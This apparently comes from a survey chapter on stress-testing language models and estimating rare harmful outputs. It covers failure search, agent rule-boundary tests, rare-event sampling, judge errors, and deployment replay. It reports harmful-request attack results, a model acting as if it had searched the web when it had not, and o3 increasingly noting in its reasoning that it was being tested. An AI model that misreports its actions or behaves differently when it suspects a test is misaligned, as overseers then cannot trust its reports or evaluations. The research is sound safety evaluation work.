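*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps Monte Carlo tree search but drops likelihood. The failures it searches for are wrong answers to questions with a checkable answer, such as exam questions or short programming tasks. Each node of the tree is a complete question that the model has already answered, whereas in the aircraft search it was a moment in an encounter. A node's children are new questions derived from it.

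The search builds two trees and chooses at each step which one to extend. To extend the *macro* tree, which covers new topics, a program groups the questions asked so far by similarity, picks a typical question from each group, and prompts a generator to write a question on something different. Extending the *micro* tree means varying the details of an existing question, for instance by swapping one name or property for another. The generator is a language model, GPT-5.2 in the main tests, with web search and a Python interpreter to check the correct answer.

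The search chooses which question to expand next by nearly the same formula as the aircraft search, but it replaces the average reward with the share of the question's children that the model got wrong. A wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, so the search doesn't measure near misses. It relies on failures being common enough to guide it, and for these models they are. Huang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions generated from five public benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, the small Llama 3.1 model got 71% to 90% of the generated questions wrong, and GPT-oss-20b got 31% to 46% wrong. The computation for each question cost less than ten cents.

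On the same Llama model, AutoDetect, an earlier tool for finding weaknesses, got wrong answers to 38% to 67% of its questions. PAIR, which keeps rewriting a prompt until the model fails, got wrong answers to only 35% to 46%. But PAIR's own measure counts only its final attempts, and by that measure it succeeded 90% to 99% of the time. A method can nearly always find a failure eventually even when the model answers most of its questions correctly.

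Huang and colleagues then sorted the failures into patterns, which they call failure modes. A language model describes the error in each wrong answer. The program groups failures that have similar questions and similar errors, and a language model writes a summary of each group. To keep the summary from being too broad, the program also gives the summarizing model similar questions that the tested model answered correctly.

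For the small Llama model, the original benchmark questions gave 4 groups of about 60 failures each, and the generated questions gave 19 groups of about 13 each. Both sets had around 240 grouped failures, so the number of failures doesn't explain the extra groups. The method may partly explain them, because the micro tree generates many variants of one question, and a dozen variants that fail for the same reason would easily form a small, tight group. The clustering program also left 32% to 51% of the failures outside any group, depending on the model.

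These rates, like the failure counts from the aircraft search, don't estimate how often a model makes errors in use. *ProbeLLM* has no disturbance model, so in the terms used for aircraft and cars, it is falsification using tree search.

A generated question may also be unfair. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that edits a prompt over several rounds to draw more unsupported claims from a model. Later rounds produced over half of the increase in the judge's severity score. But some edits made the task harder to answer from the supplied source text, or asked for information outside it. In those cases the unsupported claims were partly due to the edits. Prompts developed against one model were about as severe on others overall, but the prompts that caused failures varied between models.

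### Choosing from tests that already exist

Developers who already have a large pool of tests may only need to decide which to run first. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) studies this problem for *prompt templates*, which are fixed instructions with blanks that an application fills in for each user. The method compares each candidate test with the tests that the model has passed and runs the one that differs most from all of them. It ignores failed tests, so it can pick tests that resemble earlier failures. Earlier methods of this kind avoided such repeats, but Yoon and colleagues want them because several similar failures can show a developer what is wrong with a template.

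Each ordering of the tests was scored from 0 to 100 by how early it finds the failures, with random order scoring about 50. The best version beat random order by an average of 7.24 points on 46 templates. This version measured the difference between two texts by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses them together. The score rose from 48.3 to 82.6 on a set of navigation puzzles but fell from 49.9 to 35.6 on one set of logic puzzles. Running the tests that look least like those already passed helps only when failures look different from passes, and a developer can't be sure of that beforehand.

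### Testing agents at the boundaries of their rules

A customer-service agent built on a language model can change bookings or issue refunds, subject to written rules. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches for requests that make such an agent break a rule. It defines a *boundary* as the line between the requests a rule permits and those it forbids. For example, one airline policy requires all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. A customer with two business-class flights may move both to economy, but the agent must refuse to move only one. A boundary test sends a request from either side of the boundary and checks that the agent handles it correctly.

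The tester sees only the conversation, not the agent's instructions, so the method starts with 24 exploratory conversations in which a language model plays the customer. Agents often explain their rules, especially when they refuse something, and a language model turns these explanations into short statements such as the one about cabin classes. It writes some tests directly from the statements and others by combining a statement with one of 91 general instructions for changing a test, such as setting a number to zero or leaving out a required detail.

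In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 combinations, but the program was limited to 400 attempts. It picks the statement least similar to those it has already paired with an instruction. It then picks an instruction with a *bandit algorithm*, a method for dividing a limited number of tries among options whose value is unknown. The algorithm favours instructions that often apply and lead to tests that the agent passes. A pass scores 1, an unclear result 0.5 and a failure 0.

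Lin and colleagues' search rewards tests that the agent passes, even though it is meant to find failures. They assume that the agent follows its rules in most conversations, so a failed test may well be badly written, with the wrong expected answer. In their data, tests that agents passed were valid more often than tests they failed. They accept that the algorithm may therefore avoid instructions that expose real faults.

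They used the method to run 1,176 tests on airline, retail, telecom and banking agents that run on DeepSeek V4 Flash. An expert confirmed 12 failures, nine of them by the retail agent. Ten of the 12 came from tests that combined a statement with an instruction, so the changes to the tests were useful even though the reward discouraged failures. AgentEval, an earlier method, led to 6 confirmed failures in 350 tests, which is a higher rate, but the difference could be chance because there were so few failures.

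The tests did better at catching new faults. After changing an agent, a developer can rerun the tests the agent used to pass and see which ones now fail. To simulate this, Lin and colleagues made 16 faulty agents by rewriting one rule in each. They compared three sets of tests, including one that a language model wrote directly from the exploratory conversations.

| | *AdaT²* | AgentEval | Tests written directly |
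|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: number of tests | 300 | 90 | 126 |
| Airline: faults found, out of 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Retail: number of tests | 276 | 83 | 83 |
| Retail: faults found, out of 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

*AdaT²* found the most faults in both domains, but it also used two to three times as many tests. When Lin and colleagues compared equal numbers of tests, the directly written ones covered at least as many boundaries as the tests from single statements. But the direct method stopped early, when the language model judged that it could draw no more tests from the conversations. The combinations kept adding boundaries, between 13 and 46 per domain.

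The adaptive part of the search saved few attempts. To produce 50 tests for the airline agent, the bandit algorithm needed 52 attempts, a version that never learned from its results needed about 55, and choosing combinations at random took about 75. For the retail agent, the version without learning needed slightly fewer attempts than the bandit. Most of the saving over random choice therefore came from the initial ranking of the instructions, which put widely applicable ones first. However, the version without learning produced somewhat fewer valid tests for the airline agent.

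In every domain, the tests covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the boundaries they reached. If a test checks only that the agent refuses to change one of two flights, an agent that refuses every change will pass. A second test, in which the customer asks to change both flights and the agent has to agree, would catch that agent.

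## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model's harmful reply may be rare because it takes an unusual prompt, which may then cause it nearly every time, or because an ordinary prompt leads to it only once in many thousands of tries. Replies to the same prompt vary because a model normally draws each token at random, using the probabilities it has calculated for that position. Searches for failing prompts usually sample only one or a few replies per prompt, so they can miss harmful replies that a prompt rarely produces.

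Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million per query. Over a million queries it happens once on average, and the chance that it happens at least once is about 63%.

The *query-level risk* $Q(c)$ is the probability that a model's reply to prompt $c$ is harmful. If $P(c)$ is the share of queries that use prompt $c$, the overall failure rate is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_c P(c)\,Q(c)$$

Two models can have the same failure rate but fail in different ways. One might always fail on one prompt in a million, while the other fails one time in a million on every prompt. A tester who finds a bad prompt for the first model can reproduce the failure at will and repair it. With the second model, sending the same prompt again after a failure will almost certainly produce a harmless reply.

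Query-level risk is in one respect easier to estimate than a car's failure rate. Testing a car requires a disturbance model, which may be wrong. For a fixed prompt, the only randomness is in how the language model samples tokens, and anyone with access to its token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a given reply. However, the frequencies $P(c)$ are as hard to estimate as pedestrian behavior.

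### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues reported how much a test can miss by taking only one reply to each request. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models trained to refuse such requests. They didn't disguise the requests or try to persuade the models to comply. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

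They first generated one reply per request by choosing the most probable token at every step, the usual approximation of a model's most likely reply. They then drew 10,000 random replies to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, likeliest tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
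| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of requests with a harmful reply rose from about 5 to about 232 with more samples per request. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests after that.

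The right-hand column treats a request that fails one time in ten the same as one that fails one time in 10,000. The second has a 63% chance of being counted, though a user who makes the request once will almost certainly get a harmless answer.

Errors by the judge also count as failures. If $p$ is the true probability of a harmful reply, $m$ the share of harmful replies the judge misses and $f$ the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, then the judge flags replies at the rate

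$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose $p$ is one in a million. A judge that misses a fifth of harmful replies lowers the measured rate by a fifth, which hardly matters, but one that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 raises it a hundredfold. With that second judge, a request with no real risk would also have a 63% chance of entering the right-hand column. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce the error from these false flags.

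Olmo's low figure puts a rough limit on the judge's false alarm rate. If that rate were the same for every model and request, it could not be much above 1 in 50,000, or the judge would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. False alarms would then explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. But the rate may well differ between models, since a judge has less to misread in a one-sentence refusal than in a long, evasive answer.

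### Sampling from an altered copy

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes more than three million replies per model. To reduce this, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with an altered copy of the model as the proposal distribution. The copy behaves much like the original but gives harmful replies more often. The weight of a reply $x$ is a product over its tokens,

$$w(x) = \prod_t \frac{p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})}$$

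where $p$ is the original model's probability for the token, $q$ is the copy's, and $x_{<t}$ is the reply so far. A long product can become very large or very small, so they kept the copy close to the original in two ways. They blended the two models' probabilities at each token, and they let the copy write only the beginning of a reply before the original took over.

If half of each token's sampling probability comes from the original model, no token's ratio can exceed 2, but the weight of a 200-token reply could still reach $2^{200}$. If the copy writes only the first ten tokens and the original writes the rest, each later token contributes a factor of 1, so the weight can't exceed $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

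They tuned the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point with the cross-entropy method. Using a tenth of the requests, they drew replies from copies with randomly chosen settings. They then picked the settings that gave the harmful replies the highest weighted log-probability, and used those settings for every request.

Angell and colleagues' estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. They report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and that it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested two models on 20 leading questions designed to draw out flattery and 20 designed to draw out invented facts. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

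The brute-force estimates are a weak check when harmful replies are rare. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful reply on average, so the brute-force estimate has a relative error of 100%. Even at 1 in 1,000, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also leaves out every request for which brute force found no harmful replies. A request with a true risk of 1 in 50,000 is therefore included only if the samples happen to contain a harmful reply, which makes its brute-force estimate at least five times too high. The sampler estimated a risk of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

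### Copying the replies that come closest

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists developed in the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind. The method draws every token from the original model rather than an altered copy, and changes only how many continuations each partial reply gets. It resembles splitting, except that it keeps unpromising runs in the sample with the correct weight.

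For example, the program might start with eight partial replies to one prompt, each with a weight of 1/8. It extends each reply by a few tokens. Six now read like refusals and two have begun to comply, so it sorts them into two groups, with total weights of 6/8 and 2/8. It then draws four replies from each group, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. It splits each group's weight equally among its four draws, so each refusal now weighs 3/16 and each compliant start weighs 1/16.

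The program extends all eight again. Suppose one compliant reply turns dangerous and the other three turn harmless. At the next pause the dangerous reply forms a group of its own, and its four copies have a weight of 1/64 each. If three of them end up harmful, the estimate is 3/64, or about 5%. Eight direct samples can't give an estimate between 0 and 12.5%.

The estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups. In a group with total weight $W$ and $n$ places, a partial reply of weight $w$ is drawn for each place with probability $w/W$, and each copy gets weight $W/n$. Its copies together therefore have an expected weight of

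$$n \cdot \frac{w}{W} \cdot \frac{W}{n} = w$$

Copying thus leaves the weight unchanged on average, but the variance depends on the groups. It is low when the partial replies in a group have similar chances of ending in failure.

A judge can rarely tell from the first few tokens which replies will turn harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore first group the replies by the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while writing, and switch to the judge's score later. They tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using one prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. Each estimate used 14,336 samples.

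With random grouping, the method needed more than five times as many samples as direct Monte Carlo to reach the same precision. With grouping by the judge's score alone, it needed about 2.6 times as many. With the best mixture of activations and score, it needed a little under half as many samples as direct Monte Carlo. By the same calculation, the altered-copy method, as Liu and colleagues ran it, did worse than direct Monte Carlo on this prompt.

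Even the best version's estimates varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability being estimated, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues rank the methods by how far the average of 40 runs fell from a reference value, and the best versions came within 1% to 4%. But the reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it is uncertain by about 28%.

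They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on requests from StrongREJECT, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five runs of each method. The table gives the average estimates.

| Kind of request | 10,000 direct samples | Altered copy | Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | Weighted Ensemble, activations then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 1.77% | 2.23% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 2.06% | 3.19% |
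| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.40% | 0.31% |

The version with activations came closest to the reference in all three rows. But the failures in the top two rows are common enough to estimate by direct sampling. With the same 1,024 samples, direct Monte Carlo would have had standard errors of 0.50 and 0.60 percentage points, no larger than the 0.52 and 0.76 that Liu and colleagues report for their method. For illegal goods, the standard error would have been 0.16 points with direct Monte Carlo, against 0.07 with their method, so the method helps where the failure is rarer. The altered copy's estimate for harassment was too low by nearly half, which is consistent with a proposal that misses some kinds of harmful reply.

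Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of failure from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Using the old samples, most versions of their method estimated the new probability to within about 2%, while the altered copy gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the true value. The copy had been tuned to produce replies that failed under the old threshold, so it rarely wrote replies that failed only under the new one. A developer who revises the rules for a judge can therefore rescore the stored Weighted Ensemble replies without sampling new ones.

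### Events rarer than one in ten million

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, from September 2026, aims to estimate much smaller probabilities. The researchers again sample from an altered copy of the model, but they train it by adjusting its weights. Methods that learn from failing replies need to collect some first, which is impractical when one reply in a billion fails. This method instead uses a training signal that exists even when no failure has occurred.

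In the main tests, the event is that a chosen word appears within the next 10 to 50 tokens, and the signal is the copy's log-probability for that word, averaged over the steps. A penalty limits how far the copy's token probabilities move from the original's, and the program raises the penalty when the sample weights become too uneven. Without it, the copy might learn one way of reaching the word and neglect the others.

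Single words also make it possible to check the answers. During an ordinary run of the original model, the tester adds up the probability that the model gave to the word $v$ at each step until the word appears:

$$\hat\mu = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbb{1}\{v \text{ has not yet appeared}\}$$

The expected value of this sum is the probability that $v$ appears, and every run contributes to the estimate, even if $v$ never appears in it. For the rarest 50-token events on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, the reference values had a relative error of 0.74%. Direct sampling would need about 10¹¹ runs to reach a 10% relative error for an event with a probability of one in a billion.

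The researchers counted the samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For words with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ over 50 tokens, their method needed about 1,100 samples and direct sampling needed about 92 million. Direct sampling took about 950 times as much computation as their method for 50 tokens and 1,750 times as much for 10 tokens, counting the 38,400 runs used in training. On Gemma 2, with 2.6 billion parameters, their method needed about 1,400 samples for 10-token events in the same probability range, four times as many as on GPT-2.

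Training takes about the same computation no matter how rare the event is, so the method is wasteful for common events. The table gives results for GPT-2 when three words must appear in a fixed order within ten tokens.

| Words, in order | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from the trained copy | Direct computation ÷ the method's, training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
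| the, was, people | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| a, the, king | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

The break-even point is about 1 in 20,000. The savings were smaller when the same sort of words could appear in any order, reaching 11 times for the rarest set, because the copy then has to cover every order. The other approaches didn't reach this range. A sampler by Dorman and colleagues, which makes random changes to whole replies, found no hits for words rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

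None of these events is harmful in itself, and a harmful reply has no single word whose probability a tester could raise. The researchers suggest using a necessary condition for the failure as the signal. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, training could favour any run that issues the delete command. Runs that issue it without the permissions would waste samples but not otherwise harm the estimate. A signal that missed one way of deleting the database would be worse, because the estimate would then usually be too low.

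### From single prompts to all prompts

The risk of a harmful reply measured for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk for another wording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about 9 in 10 million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording, some 200,000 times as high. If users chose all 26 wordings equally often, the average risk would be at least 0.7%, nearly all of it from a few wordings. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, but direct sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful replies sooner.

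Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had already set out a way to go from a sample of prompts to a whole deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 99.9% of prompts have a less than 1% risk of producing a harmful output, a thousand random prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one with a risk of 1% or more. With many more prompts, the highest risk depends on extreme prompts that the test sample doesn't contain. Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of these prompts by extrapolating from the test sample with *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

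Their forecast needs the risk of each test prompt. They found that sampling took too much computation, according to Angell and colleagues, and instead used the probability of one fixed harmful text. This proxy can be far too low, because a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. Importance sampling can now estimate each prompt's risk and replace the proxy, but the forecast still needs the extrapolation.

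Angell and colleagues tested the formula on their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% of them to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. They split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were probably rewordings of requests already in the first group. All the prompts were also harmful requests, while real users mostly ask other things.

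*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the case where only the prompt is random. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), the prompts are strings of independently drawn tokens, the model always outputs its most likely next token, and the event is that the model outputs a particular token. Reference values came from running models with one, two and four layers on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts.

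Wu and Hilton's importance samplers search for prompts that trigger the target token. For the rarest tokens, they often find no such prompts and estimate the probability as zero. Another of their methods records the model's final activation for each of $n$ prompts, splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, and combines every such part with every remainder, so a thousand prompts give a million combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, although they aren't, and tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

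Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations instead. They score each activation, a list of 512 numbers, by the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token, which is negative until the target token ranks first. The program raises this margin in stages until it reaches zero. It accepts or rejects changes to the copied activations using a distribution fitted to real ones.

Which method is better depends on how much a tester minds underestimates. Parulekar and Liu measure the penalty for estimating $\hat p$ when the truth is $p$ as

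$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. With $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. With $\alpha = 2$, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times the penalty for the high one.

At 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. At 2, the older method did best because it tends to overestimate, so a safety auditor might still prefer it. The reference probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion came up about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

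These probabilities can't be compared with those for replies, because users don't type random strings of tokens. Splitting in activation space may also produce activations that no text would cause, and these may account for part of the estimated probability.

### Larger models and longer runs

All of these results come from open models with at most about 14 billion parameters, and the methods that worked best need access to a model's weights or activations. Developers have this access for their own models, but outside auditors usually don't. An auditor could run Weighted Ensemble on a closed model using only the judge's score, if the interface lets them continue a partly written reply. That version gave usable estimates on Llama but did worse than direct sampling on the story model.

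The studies of replies also tested single answers from models that don't reason at length first. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the weights to conversations. The simulated user writes with the same probabilities in both cases, so the weight depends only on the model's own tokens. The weights become more uneven as the number of tokens grows. If the ratio for each token typically differs from 1 by 10%, independently of the others, then over 50 tokens, 1,000 samples are worth about 600 equally weighted ones. Over 1,000 tokens, they are worth less than one.

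Weighted Ensemble has no such product of ratios, but it has to copy unfinished runs. For a written reply, this means copying text. If an agent has changed files or sent messages, the tester must also copy the state of everything it has touched. The aircraft tests could go back to any moment by replaying a list of random seeds, but an agent connected to a live website can't be returned to an earlier state.

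## Using failure search to direct expert review of language models

An expert who checks a language model's replies for dangerous content has limited time, and almost all the replies are harmless. Testers therefore often have a judge read every reply and send the expert only the ones it flags. But when failures are rare, most flags are mistakes.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If $\pi$ is the share of replies that fail, the share of flags that are correct is

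$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

In a million ordinary replies with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 10,000 good replies, so about 0.9% of its flags are correct. If a search finds prompts that raise the failure rate to 1 in 10, the same judge flags 90,000 failures and 9,000 good replies in a million replies to those prompts, so about 91% of its flags are correct.

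| What the expert reads | Share of all replies that fail | Flags that are correct | Replies read per real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies, no judge | 1 in 10,000 | not applicable | 10,000 |
| Flagged ordinary replies | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 112 |
| Flagged replies from a weak search | 1 in 100 | 48% | 2.1 |
| Flagged replies from a strong search | 1 in 10 | 91% | 1.1 |

Even the weak search removes most of the wasted reading. Its failure rate is about what Lin and colleagues found in customer-service agents.

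How many hours this saves depends on how long each check takes. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of work by a model, at a cost of $86. At that pace, an expert would need about 204 hours to find one real failure among the flagged ordinary replies, and about two hours with the strong search. Safety flags may be quicker or slower to check, but the strong search would still reduce the time by a factor of about 100.

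Counting failures per hour still overstates the gain if the search keeps returning one failure in different words. Lee and colleagues had to sort their near mid-air collisions into groups by hand, and a chemist who has confirmed one dangerous recipe learns little from checking forty variants of it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should depend on risk and also on whether anyone can act on an error, how much harm it would do and how much effort the check takes. In its benchmark, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on wrong-answer exposure when reviewers could check 20% of the replies. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that measure depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors people can act on.

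### When the search exploits the judge

The calculation assumes that the judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, wherever they come from. A search for high judge scores breaks this assumption because it keeps any reply that scores highly, including good replies that the judge scores wrongly. If the judge wrongly flags 30% of the good replies that a strong search produces, only 25% of the flags are correct.

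Repeated attempts have the same effect even without any optimisation, because every extra reply gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how accurately automatic judges identify harmful replies. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and had people label 6,642 of the replies that an automatic judge had flagged. They then gave four other judges a set of these replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One widely used judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of the replies from a larger Gemma model.

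Those figures cover only replies that had already triggered one judge. They leave out the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right, so they don't show that judges are useless on ordinary replies. But an expert's queue consists of such flagged replies, and a second judge would do little to sort it. Taking a vote among several judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

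The judge's errors also changed which attack looked best. On a small Gemma model, a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed. For several attacks, the researchers also tracked replies during optimisation and found no clear rise in how harmful people judged them.

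The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 20% chance of being correct, independently of the others, ten flags have an 89% chance of including at least one real failure. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because replies that mislead the judge often resemble each other.

Checking the flagged replies with more judges doesn't establish how many are real failures. The search system in *REPRO* (2026) succeeded on every request according to its own judge, and re-scoring the accepted replies gave the same result. Its developers acknowledge that re-scoring can reveal false positives but can't put a limit on their share, because the judge being checked had also steered the search. They leave comparison with an independent standard as an open question.

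### Auditing the judge

Experts therefore have to spend some of their time checking the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only flagged replies, which shows how often a flag is wrong but not how many failures the judge missed. To measure the misses, experts also need to label a random sample of the replies that the judge passed.

Search also makes this audit easier. Among ordinary replies that the judge in the example passes, about 1 in 100,000 is a failure, so an expert who reads 300 will almost certainly find none. Among replies from the strong search that the judge passes, about 1 in 90 is a failure, so 300 would include about three. But if the judge's score guides the search, the search moves away from any failure that the judge doesn't detect. An expert could read every reply the search produced without seeing that failure, so part of the random sample has to come from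 ordinary use.

A random sample of practical size can reveal only fairly common failures. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the $3/N$ rule to expert review. Before a team can justify skipping review of a kind of work because its error rate is below $q$, it needs about $3/q$ audits of that work that find no errors. That is 300 audits for an error rate of 1 in 100 and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a budget between cheap judge scores and expert labels. The share spent on expert labels should equal the share of the estimate's variance that comes from uncertainty about the judge. If uncertainty about the judge accounts for three quarters of the variance but experts receive half of the money, the team should move money from judge scores to expert labels. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), once the judge's errors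 are large enough, the best policy is to have people rate everything.

Those rules are meant for estimating an average. Teams usually do this by collecting expert labels on a random subset, as *Metric Match* (2026) notes. If people review only suspicious items, they miss some errors, even when errors are common. In *ACT as Human* (2025), people corrected the training labels that a critic model flagged as doubtful, but the critic missed some of the errors. An additional 10% of human labelling nearly closed the resulting performance gap on four of six datasets.

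### Resetting and replaying a language model

The aircraft search could return to any moment of an encounter by supplying the same list of seeds. A tester with an open model can do much the same by fixing the weights and the random seed. The company behind a closed model may change or withdraw it without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models for this reason, and because companies often suspended the researchers' accounts when the researchers submitted harmful requests.

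*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests a new model by replaying past conversations. A program cuts a conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. The results can be wrong if the replay differs from the live service. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, and they attribute most of the error to such differences.

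Agents are harder to replay, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to the network. A third model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the rate was 11.6%. The test used sessions from OpenAI's own staff, and an agent might still react to differences the third model missed.

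### A disturbance model from real traffic

Lee and colleagues drew their starting positions from a model built on radar recordings. ASTPrompter had no such records and used perplexity as a substitute for likelihood. OpenAI has records of what users type, and Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to predict how often new models would misbehave. In stress-testing terms, this is direct Monte Carlo with real traffic as the disturbance model.

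They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and, for GPT-5.4, froze the predictions before looking at the results. In 13 cases the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, and the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it in seven. But averaged over all 20 kinds, the replays were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. The sample left out business customers, programmers who use OpenAI's models through their own software, and conversations with attached files.

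Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Rates predicted from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for rates predicted from OpenAI's recent data.

A search is still needed when real traffic is available, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling for such failures but haven't done so yet. Past conversations are also a less reliable guide to future use than the radar-based model is to future flights, because people who want a harmful answer change their wording when a model refuses, whereas pilots don't look for manoeuvres that defeat the collision-avoidance system. A new model with new abilities will also attract requests that the old one never received.

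### Models that recognise a test

ACAS X gives the same advisory in a simulator as in the air if its inputs are the same. A language model's input can include signs of a test, such as an exam-style question or an implausibly neat story, and the model may behave differently because of them. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest closed model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The benchmark measures how well models can do this when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

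In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined a stage of training meant only to make o3, a reasoning model, more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had found that such awareness affected how often o3 misbehaved.

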